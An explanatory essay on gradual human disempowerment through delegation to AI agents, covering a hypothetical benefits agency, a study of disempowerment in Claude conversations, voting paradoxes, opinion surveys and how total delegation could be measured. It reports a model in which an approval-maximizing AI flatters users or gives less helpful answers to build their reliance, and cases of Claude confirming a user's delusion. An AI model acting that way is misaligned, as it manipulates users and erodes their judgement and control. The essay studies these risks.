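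Returning to human decisions would be unrealistic for the agency, but not impossible. It could keep the agent running while it retrained people, and lawmakers could simplify the rules. The agency could also borrow caseworkers from other agencies, unless those agencies had delegated their own decisions too, so its ability to return depends partly on how much has been delegated in total.

An agency that can't do without an AI agent doesn't have to obey it either. Thirty caseworkers could decide 3,750 claims a year by hand even under the harder rules, easily enough to reveal a pattern of unfair refusals. The government could then change the agent's instructions or buy a different agent. Sienicki and Sienicki care about whether people can shape the goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, and don't require them to supervise every action.

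The agency would lose those abilities only if several more things went wrong. For example, the agent might also decide the appeals and write the reports that ministers and auditors read, until nobody outside had independent evidence of its mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, people lose the capacity to judge, and they then become unable to contest decisions even though they can still vote. This sequence is theoretical, and the agency could interrupt it fairly cheaply by having a few dozen people keep practising those skills.

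Showing that a loss is permanent requires an even stronger argument. A seven-year rebuilding programme would be painful, but societies have completed longer ones. The argument would have to explain why nobody could start such a programme later. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a long failure to recover doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use, is about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

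Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows someone's true values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded this potential in the rest from none to severe.

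Only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about surveillance. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate alone would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

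Milder cases were much more common in some areas. The potential for disempowerment was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

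Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by grading more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discuss can't explain all of the increase. People may also have become more willing to confide in AI, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple mistakes, leaving troubled conversations as a larger share of those that users rated.

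Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, but rated conversations much lower when there were signs that they had acted against their values. People may therefore like being told what to do until they see the result. Claude graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can label a mild case as moderate.

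### How reliance could grow through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, mathematically models how such a relationship could develop. In the model, a person can come to depend on an AI that can only give advice, even though this seems safe because they are free to ignore it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

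The model tracks ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of conversation it becomes

ε(next) = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI's reward is the user's approval, and Oberman assumes people approve more of an adviser they rely on more. In each round the AI can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the user.

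In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises a new user's ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 approval in every later round, and approval counts for 5% less with each round of delay. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from the first such message add up to about 0.097, so an AI that maximizes approval never builds reliance. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to about 0.102, so the same AI does build reliance.

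A safety check at launch is therefore not enough, because the conversation changes how much the person relies on the AI. Oberman finds that an outside limit on ε bounds how much control the person can lose through reliance. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed.

Oberman calls the model a caricature and doesn't fit it to data. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are consistent with the assumption about approval, but those ratings tracked potential harm, not reliance.

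### Why these findings don't measure society's loss

Neither the conversation study nor the advice model measures how much influence people are losing over society. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, and they don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. An employer's use of AI could leave a worker unneeded or with less bargaining power, even if the worker has flawless conversations with Claude or refuses to use AI.

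The rates could fall even as aggregate delegation rises. Software made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates, but it is also where people grant agents the most autonomy. If more use shifted to programming, the average conversation would look safer.

Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment is a more permanent and structural kind of loss. They suggest a possible link, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects their own values less. Important work could then drift away from human values before any agent competes with humans directly. Oberman describes the model's guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". It relies on a limit that the AI can't influence, and the people who would set such a limit for a whole society use AI too.

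### Would owners and voters keep control?

The most detailed criticism comes from researcher Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes. Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that humans will still own the capital. They would receive the income from it, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. As customers, humans with money would also decide which AI-made culture succeeds. Davidson therefore expects some humans to gain much more power, but doesn't expect humans as a whole to lose it.

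Kulveit and colleagues respond in part with a historical case from an essay by Beren Millidge. English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not protect people when technology changes quickly. Ownership can also give people little control. Most people with a pension own small shares of many companies and direct none of them.

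Davidson's objection is still strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would. Davidson agrees, and finds the argument for gradual disempowerment far more convincing if markets and cultural change disempower most people while those who own capital and control AI keep their position. For a benefit claimant with no wages and no shares, it may hardly matter whether the power went to machines or to a few hundred people. It matters more for the remedy, because powerful humans have their own reasons to stop the process before they lose power too.

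### Could well-aligned AI protect people?

An AI that reliably did what its users wanted could warn them that they were losing power. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would give up their own power while truthful assistants told them what was happening. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. He also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. He thinks that if AI is better informed and better motivated than people, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

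*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers some support. In its framework, humanity keeps control over the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. People already keep this kind of control when they rely on pilots and surgeons.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because society can drift toward disempowerment even if every system follows its instructions. A perfectly obedient AI at the benefits agency serves the agency, whose interests can differ from the claimant's. Warnings don't solve a commons problem either, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas showed with their model of automating firms. Davidson's answer, that only a few actors need to agree, fits the companies that build AI better than the millions of firms and agencies that use it.

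Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. He imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and fierce competition, where people come to prefer AI that plays down long-term risks and adopt beliefs that justify that preference. A minority keeps using truthful AI, but that group's share of the economy shrinks. He finds this case more convincing than he had expected, but still guesses that everyone losing power despite solved technical alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

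Relying on institutions instead raises the question of who controls them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the hope that laws and other institutions will protect humans regardless of what AI values. If AI remains a tool, people's safety depends on how much those who control it care about everyone else. If binding laws protect people after they have lost their leverage, their safety depends on whoever enforces those laws. Institutions can still be useful, but somebody with power has to keep wanting them to work.

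### Is delegating to AI different from delegating to experts?

People have long delegated important decisions to surgeons, fund managers and ministers, usually without being able to do the job themselves. Most of these arrangements are reversible, because patients can change doctors and voters can change governments. If this delegation hasn't disempowered humanity, delegation to AI might not either.

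Kulveit and colleagues argue that delegating to AI differs from earlier delegation, which moved power between humans. Surgeons and ministers need wages, have families, and live under the same laws as everyone else, and officials can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI removes those ties even if the service improves. Earlier technology took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually compete with people in nearly all thinking work.

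This is a good reason not to treat the history of delegation as proof of safety, but it is much weaker where people still decide the purpose and can choose between suppliers. For example, a saver who moves money from a human fund manager to an AI one can move it again.

### Would people resist in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a sociological objection to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which feedback always makes things worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organize. Some may reject AI simply because they feel that others are forcing it on them. He borrows a metaphor from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide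 whether to walk through it.

Jedlička's criticism isn't entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest. They argue that governments with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect, though they also think people can still intervene. But Jedlička is right that they say little about how strong the opposition might be.

He expects instead that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", and that the conflict could do more damage than the technology. He also counts lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome, so resistance might come after it had become very hard to go back.

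Davidson argues that AI takeovers and coups might become obvious only when it was too late, whereas a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and could take just a few years. The invented benefits agency would need five years to rebuild from 30 caseworkers, even under its old rules. Relative disempowerment is also hard to notice, because it could coincide with rising incomes and better public services. People who are satisfied with a service seldom ask how many of its former staff could still run it.

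## Did nobody choose the total, and does that matter?

Nobody set the total amount that society delegates to AI, so in that narrow sense nobody chose it. But a small number of developers, employers and governments are deliberately increasing it, and some of the people involved have a fair idea of where it is heading. The lack of a plan isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes one if the people affected would refuse the result and have no practical way to change it.

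### Intention, foresight and authority

"Nobody chose it" might mean that nobody intended the total, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody had the authority to decide it.

Probably nobody intended the total amount of work delegated to AI. Anthropic made auto mode the default to fix problems in its own product, and the technology chief who told engineers to double their output with AI wanted more software. But people can intend an increase without intending a specific level. Companies that sell AI agents want people to use more of them, even if they have no particular total in mind.

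It is much harder to argue that nobody foresaw the total than that nobody chose it. Researchers have been warning for years that people could gradually lose influence to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large lab. He thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and that AI would end up ruling humanity, though he would have preferred a different outcome. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but Teslo reports often meeting the same attitude in San Francisco. Nobody seems to have foreseen the details, such as how many decisions AI would take over in which fields, and a programmer who saves a rule to avoid a prompt probably isn't thinking about any of this. The people with the most influence over the total seem the most likely to have foreseen it.

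No institution has authority over the world total, and within a country many bodies share authority. A medical regulator may control how hospitals use AI but has no say over banks. Americans disagree about who should be in charge. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. In a Fox News poll, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor itself.

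But governments have the authority to forbid agents to make certain decisions, for example, or to require a human signature. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in 2026 leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump opposed one because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. His position concerned the pace of development, not how much AI should do unreviewed. But the pace strongly affects how much there is to delegate, so it would be misleading to say that nobody in power had made a relevant choice.

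### How far is it a choice by a few?

Defaults give a few companies wide reach. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). The search companies decided to put the summaries there. Reading a summary doesn't give an agent any autonomy, but it can make people more dependent on AI. The chatbot market is also concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot.

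A company's choice of default can affect far more people than any one user's choice of setting. Suppose an agent has a million users. If it asks for permission by default, 300,000 of them turn the prompts off. If the prompts are off by default, 900,000 leave them off. The company's choice of default then changes the outcome for 600,000 people.

Employers also decide for many people at once. In July and August 2026, 31% of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI, and 44% said they used it for work, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. If everyone who is required to use AI does so, about seven in ten people who use it at work are required to. The respondents came from a non-random online panel, so the figures are approximate. Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* describes a 2025 survey in which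 more than a quarter of the state's employed adults, and 44% of those with graduate degrees, said their job required them to use AI.

But these few deciders have less control than one might infer from the numbers. Many Claude Code users were switching off permission checks before Anthropic changed the default, so the company was partly following them. A developer that insisted on prompts might lose customers to one that didn't. An employer can require staff to use AI but may not know how carefully they check its work.

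One way to judge how much someone chose the total is to ask how different it would be if they had decided otherwise. If a single user had, the total would be the same. If one leading developer had, it might be very different for a few months, then less so as rivals took over its customers. Leading developers acting together, or a large government, could change it a great deal. So a few parties could have chosen the total, but only by acting jointly or through the state. So far, they have mostly chosen the direction of change and some of its speed.

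The public suspects more planning than this. In a CBS News poll, big majorities thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or simplify people's tasks. The companies may well have all of these motives, but that doesn't mean anyone planned the total amount of delegation. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, quoted in Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982), thought that when people see a well-ordered arrangement, they instinctively assume someone arranged it on purpose.

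### How three fair votes can produce an unwanted total

People can end up with a total they reject even when they vote on every part of it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether AI should make the decisions in hiring, medicine and policing. Ana objects to AI in hiring, Ben to AI in medicine and Chloe to AI in policing, and each accepts it in the other two fields. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, so AI decides in all three fields, though no voter accepts it in all three.

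This can happen even if nobody outside the group is harmed. The two people who carry each vote want that result and want each other to vote for it, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

How bad the outcome is depends on how strongly they object. If each of them cares equally about the three fields, they have each got their way in two out of three and would all rather have AI everywhere than nowhere. But suppose each gains 1 from AI in a field they accept and loses 3 from AI in the field they object to. If the fields come to a vote one at a time, their results are:

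| Where AI decides | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hiring and medicine | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each step passes by two votes to one. Ana loses the vote on hiring, but she still gains from AI in medicine, so she votes for that. She and Ben then outvote Chloe on policing. All three end up worse off than at the start and would vote to go back. If they did, Ben and Chloe could again outvote Ana to bring AI into hiring, and the sequence could repeat. Every combination of AI uses would lose a vote against some other combination, so voting on the total wouldn't settle the matter either.

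Political theorists have long studied such cases. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer allow each voter to care more about some issues than others, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. In Ostrogorski's paradox, combining the majority's choice on each issue can produce a package that loses to a different one. In the special case called Anscombe's paradox, that package may not even have majority support.

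Anscombe's version doesn't depend on anyone having strong feelings. Suppose Ana now accepts AI only in hiring, Ben only in medicine and Chloe only in policing, and two more voters, Dev and Eva, want it in all three. Each proposal passes by three to two, but Ana, Ben and Chloe each lose two votes out of three. If all five then voted on using AI in all three fields or in none, and each gave the fields equal weight, "none" would win by three to two. Plus magazine gives an example with the same structure, about a household in which two people vote no to everything.

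The original example with three voters is closer to the multiple election paradox, in which the winning combination is one that few or no voters chose. It isn't Anscombe's paradox, because each voter is on the winning side in most of the votes. Grandi shows in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that the multiple election paradox, Ostrogorski's and two others share a structure. Roughly, every voter respects some rule, but the majority's combined answer breaks it. In the example, each person would let AI decide in at most two fields, but the group lets it decide in three.

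Real opinion on moderate uses of AI might follow this pattern. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that majorities of US adults would give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), finding financial crime (70%), finding benefit fraud (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). From these figures alone, the share who would accept all five could be anywhere from 0% to 61%. It is probably well above zero, since people who are comfortable with one use tend to be comfortable with others, but the separate majorities don't show that a majority would accept all five.

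Proposals to let AI make high-stakes decisions without human supervision would probably each fail on their own, so no paradox of aggregation is needed to explain why people would reject them together. Fewer than one in ten people in the 2026 Rutgers survey would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

### Can an unplanned total be a good one?

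Many useful arrangements have no designer. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble on institutions that result from human action but not from human design, and the economist Friedrich Hayek later took the title of an essay from this idea. Languages are the usual example. English grammar developed without a designer, and few people would expect a designed grammar to work better.

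Hayek argued that unplanned orders can work better than planned ones because they draw on knowledge that no planner could collect. This applies well to delegation. A programmer knows whether a test can safely run unattended, and a shopkeeper knows which customers' questions are routine. A ministry that tried to set how much autonomy each of them should give AI would usually know less than they do, and would find it hard to keep up as the tools changed.

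In *Invisible-hand explanations*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1978) examined accounts of how social patterns arise among people who don't have those patterns in mind. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguishes two models of these explanations. An aggregative explanation describes how many separate actions add up to a pattern, while an evolutionary one describes how a pattern survives because it does something useful. She argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners have confused the two.

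Aggregation explains how the total arose but gives no reason to think it is good. To be confident of that, we would need something like selection, in which harmful levels of delegation died out and useful ones spread. Firms do face selection, but it favours whatever keeps the firm in business. Whole societies have had only a few years with AI agents, hardly long enough for one to learn from another's mistakes. English grammar, by contrast, has been corrected for centuries by people who needed others to understand them.

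Hayek's argument also depends on people being able to act on what they know. Prices reflect a lot about what an agent costs its user, but very little about the loss of a reserve of skilled doctors, because nobody charges the hospital for it. Better information wouldn't be enough if each person were still better off delegating.

Defenders of unplanned orders can reply that the alternative is a real government, with its own errors and interests, rather than an ideal planner. Barry noted in *In Defense of the Invisible Hand* (1985) that doubt was growing about whether the state could improve on markets, though he acknowledged that some of the most original economic theorists, including Frank Hahn, criticized the invisible hand. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Such doubts are a good argument against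 detailed control of the total, but a weaker one for leaving it alone, because about six in ten Americans weren't confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly either.

### Consent and responsibility

The democratic objection is that people should have a say in decisions that greatly change how they live, even when the result would be good for them. Teslo raises it about "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust its future to a superintelligent AI, and asks how most people would get to consent. Handover is a poor model of today's delegation because it is far more extreme than letting agents run tests, and because somebody would have to carry it out. But the question of consent still applies if separate decisions could lead to something similar.

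A defender can answer that people have consented indirectly, because they live in democracies that let firms run their own affairs and can elect politicians who promise to change the rules. This is a good answer for most unplanned outcomes, but it is weaker when voters persistently want something and have no obvious party to vote for. In the Annenberg surveys, 65% said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so that summer. Yet AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that in September 39% of adults trusted neither major party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Voters may care more about other issues, in which case the system is working as usual. But indirect consent also requires that a later government could reverse course without too much harm, which becomes less likely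 as dependence on AI grows.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a total that nobody chose. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to blame any one of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization, but Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly, which on the usual reading means neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

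Suppose a region's hospitals let unaided scan reading lapse one by one, leaving too few skilled doctors for an emergency. No one is in charge of all the hospitals. Blaming all the managers equally would treat one who warned the others like one who ignored the warning. By Thompson's criteria, a manager would be responsible to the extent that their decision contributed to the shortage and they knew, or could easily have found out, what the other hospitals were doing. A manager whose hospital would otherwise have closed would have a partial excuse.

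The same reasoning assigns more responsibility to a developer that sets a default than to a user who accepts it, because the developer affects more people and usually knows more about the effects. It doesn't make anyone responsible for the whole total. Thompson's officials worked for one state, whose legislature could question them, whereas the people who grant autonomy to agents work for thousands of firms in many countries. If most of them can truthfully say they didn't know what the others were doing, personal responsibility will account for little of the total. Published figures on how much others delegate would make that excuse harder to use.

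### How much control do people want?

Surveys consistently suggest that people use AI and want more say over it. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 US adults how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives. Only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. When asked about how AI is used, 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% weren't sure. Yet 73% would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

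AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. Gottfried and colleagues had found almost the same share, 63%, in February. But "human control" is vague. Some people may have been thinking of preventing a runaway superintelligence, and others of having a person approve each decision.

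More specific survey questions come closer to measuring views on delegation. YouGov asked Americans what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight. 65% definitely wouldn't let it fly a plane they were on, and 55% definitely wouldn't let it decide whether an employer hired them. The most acceptable task was negotiating the price of a major purchase, which 28% would definitely or probably allow. In a February 2026 survey by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

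People seem to want humans involved even where it might not help. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Eighty-one percent chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose a human alone, and 3% chose AI alone. Some may have expected the pair to be more accurate than either alone, and others may have wanted a person who could be held responsible for mistakes.

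None of these questions measures support for a particular total. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without thinking people delegate too much to it. The questions also rarely mention trade-offs, such as the longer wait a patient might face for a scan if a human reviewer is required. When voters had to say whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026).

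Another problem is that people know little about AI. Respondents to the 2026 Rutgers survey judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users got 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. Voters' opinions count regardless of what they know, but answers based on so little knowledge could change quickly.

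Some opinions do change. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centers in their area, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The view that government had done too little was steadier, and it wasn't limited to people who avoid AI, since 63% of heavy users held it. All of these surveys covered only Americans, so they don't show what people elsewhere would accept.

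### Would the same people have voted for it?

Kahn's test is whether the people whose choices produced an outcome would have voted for it. People may answer a pollster carelessly, so a better test compares what they choose for themselves when money is at stake to what they want for everyone.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They recruited parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18 through an online research platform, with 1,992 in the two main experiments. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, to help with their child's education. The researchers then drew a random sum. Parents who had offered more than that sum got the subscription, and the others got the money, so nobody gained by misstating what the subscription was worth to them. Parents gave a separate figure for each of four cases, in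 which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

The average offer rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. Between the lowest case and the highest, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%. In follow-up experiments, wide use hardly affected how good parents thought AI was. They seem mainly to have feared that their own child would fall behind.

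All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. Half, chosen at random, also read about an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when working without it. The warning changed their beliefs a good deal but had almost no effect on what they would pay. However, 57% of those who read it said they would prefer a world in which AI was off limits to every student, compared with 44% of the others.

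So the same people who would pay for AI might vote to ban it, and their willingness to pay isn't good evidence that they endorse its wide use. But the ban had a majority only among parents who had read the warning, so the result of Kahn's test depended on what the voters knew. The parents also had to choose between AI and no AI. Many might have preferred a version of the tool that guided students instead of giving them answers, which did little or no lasting harm in the experiment behind the warning.

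In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also put a dollar value on the collective choice, using an experiment on college students' use of TikTok and Instagram. The standard measure, which assumes that everyone else keeps using the platform, showed that students benefited, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers counted the effects on nonusers. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives average values of $55 for access to TikTok and $39 for Instagram. When the whole campus would lose access, the averages, including nonusers, were −$24 and −$43. When asked why they used a product they wished everyone would lose, students most often said they feared missing out.

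Neither experiment involved AI agents, and a programmer who lets an agent run tests has less reason than a student to care what everyone else is doing. Researchers could still adapt the method by asking programmers how much money they would need to give up their agents for a month, and then how much they would need, or would pay, if everyone else in their industry did the same.

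## Could anyone measure the total?

Nobody can measure aggregate delegation today, because people haven't agreed on what to count and no organization can see more than part of it. But statistical offices estimate the size of whole economies from samples and conventions, and they could probably estimate some kinds of delegation the same way, at least well enough to follow the trend. Dependence on AI would be much harder to measure than the number of actions agents take without review.

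### What would the total count?

Researchers could count agents, sessions, tool calls, hours, money or decisions, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose one agent spends an hour repairing a program while another decides 50 loan applications:

| Unit | Programming agent | Lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 50 |
| Tool calls | 200 | 100 |
| Running time | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
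| Cost of running it | $10 | $2 |
| Decisions about people outside the firm | 0 | 50 |

Most of this delegation is in programming when measured by tool calls, time or cost, but nearly all of it is in lending when measured by sessions or by decisions about other people. Anthropic counted tool calls in its February study and warned that this over-represents work with many small steps, such as editing the same files repeatedly. Software made up nearly half of agents' activity by that count, but its share might be much smaller in a count of decisions.

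It isn't clear what counts as one agent. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its task, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers had no way to tell when this had happened. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so a person who held 30 chats in a month would have 30 identifiers. Under a plan Estonia is considering, the same person could register only one agent.

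Hours and spending are imperfect measures because both can fall while agents do more. A faster model finishes sooner, and several agents working side by side shorten the job. If agents take a billion actions at one cent each, and a year later take five billion at a tenth of a cent each, spending falls from $10 million to $5 million while the number of actions rises fivefold.

Counting decisions would come closest to measuring the delegation that the argument describes, but someone has to judge which of an agent's steps are decisions. Anthropic has used a classifier to do this for Claude Code sessions, so it is possible on a large scale, though a better classifier might find more decisions in the same session.

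A count also needs a rule for classifying how independently the agent acted. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches it. It treats the level as a design choice by developers. A tally by level would therefore record the supervision developers planned, which can differ a good deal from what users do. For example, Claude Code's permission prompts were designed for people who read them, but users may approve them without reading.

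None of these units measures dependence, since an agent might take a million actions that nobody would miss. To measure dependence, researchers would have to find out what happens without AI, for example by recording how much of its work a firm can still do during an outage.

An arbitrary unit can still be useful if people stick to it. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out unpaid housework, a large omission, but economists can still follow its growth because they leave housework out every year. Anthropic similarly uses its autonomy scores to compare actions with one another, not as precise measurements.

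### Why a steady share can hide a growing total

Companies find it easier to publish shares than totals, because they can estimate a share from a sample. Anthropic's study found that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human, but it didn't give the total number of calls customers made. Without that total, nobody can work out how many calls had no human involved.

If the share of actions without human involvement stays at 27% while total actions grow from 1 million to 10 million, the number of unsupervised actions rises from 270,000 to 2.7 million. To keep that number at 270,000, people would have to be involved in 97.3% of the 10 million actions.

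A share can even improve while the most worrying kind of delegation spreads. Suppose the 1 million actions consist of software work and payments, and software then grows much faster:

| | Software | Payments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions at first | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Without a human | 225,000 (25%) | 45,000 (45%) | 270,000 (27%) |
| Actions later | 9,800,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |
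| Without a human | 2,450,000 (25%) | 180,000 (90%) | 2,630,000 (26.3%) |

The overall unsupervised share falls a little, even though agents now make 90% of payments without a human, up from 45%. Anyone watching only the overall share would think supervision had improved slightly.

Totals can mislead too. If developers redesign an agent to work in smaller steps, the number of actions goes up while the work stays the same. A tenfold increase in unsupervised file edits may also matter less than a few hundred more unsupervised loan refusals. Useful statistics would therefore give both the number and the share of unsupervised actions for each kind of action.

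### What can each party see?

Several parties handle every action an agent takes, and each sees a different part of it:

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Company that supplies the model | Requests to its own model | Rivals' traffic, or checks that customers make later |
| Firm that runs the agent | Its own agent's whole workflow | Other firms' agents |
| Bank, shop or website | Requests that reach it | Whether a person or an agent sent them |
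| Cloud company | How much computing power a customer uses | What the customer uses it for |

Requests to Anthropic's API arrive separately, and the company has no reliable way to link them into sessions. A hundred tool calls might come from one agent working through a long task or from a hundred agents doing one thing each. Anthropic also can't always tell whether an action was real. Its researchers believed that many of the apparent data thefts in their sample were security tests, and they didn't know whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through.

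Regulators face the same division of knowledge. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know the models' weaknesses. Commercial confidentiality often stops them from sharing what they know. Reed and colleagues were writing about who should be responsible for harm, but a statistician trying to measure total delegation would face the same obstacle.

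Businesses may have trouble counting the agents that buy from them or message them, because many people give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US standards agency, warns that a company serving consumers may then struggle to tell the agent from the customer. Employers also find it hard to keep a central list of agents that run on employees' own computers, so a firm may not know how many agents it has.

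No supplier sees the agents that people run on their own hardware with downloaded models. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could detect the largest deployments by their use of computing power, but this would miss an agent running on a personal computer. A survey could find that agent because its owner knows about it, but the owner probably doesn't know how many actions it took last month. A national estimate would therefore have to combine surveys of who lets agents do what with the logs that suppliers and firms hold.

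### Which instruments exist?

Researchers and governments have proposed or built several instruments that could help measure the total. Most of them serve another purpose, such as security or accident prevention.

| Instrument | What it would count | Who would run it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Income attributable to AI | Probably statistical offices | Proposal |
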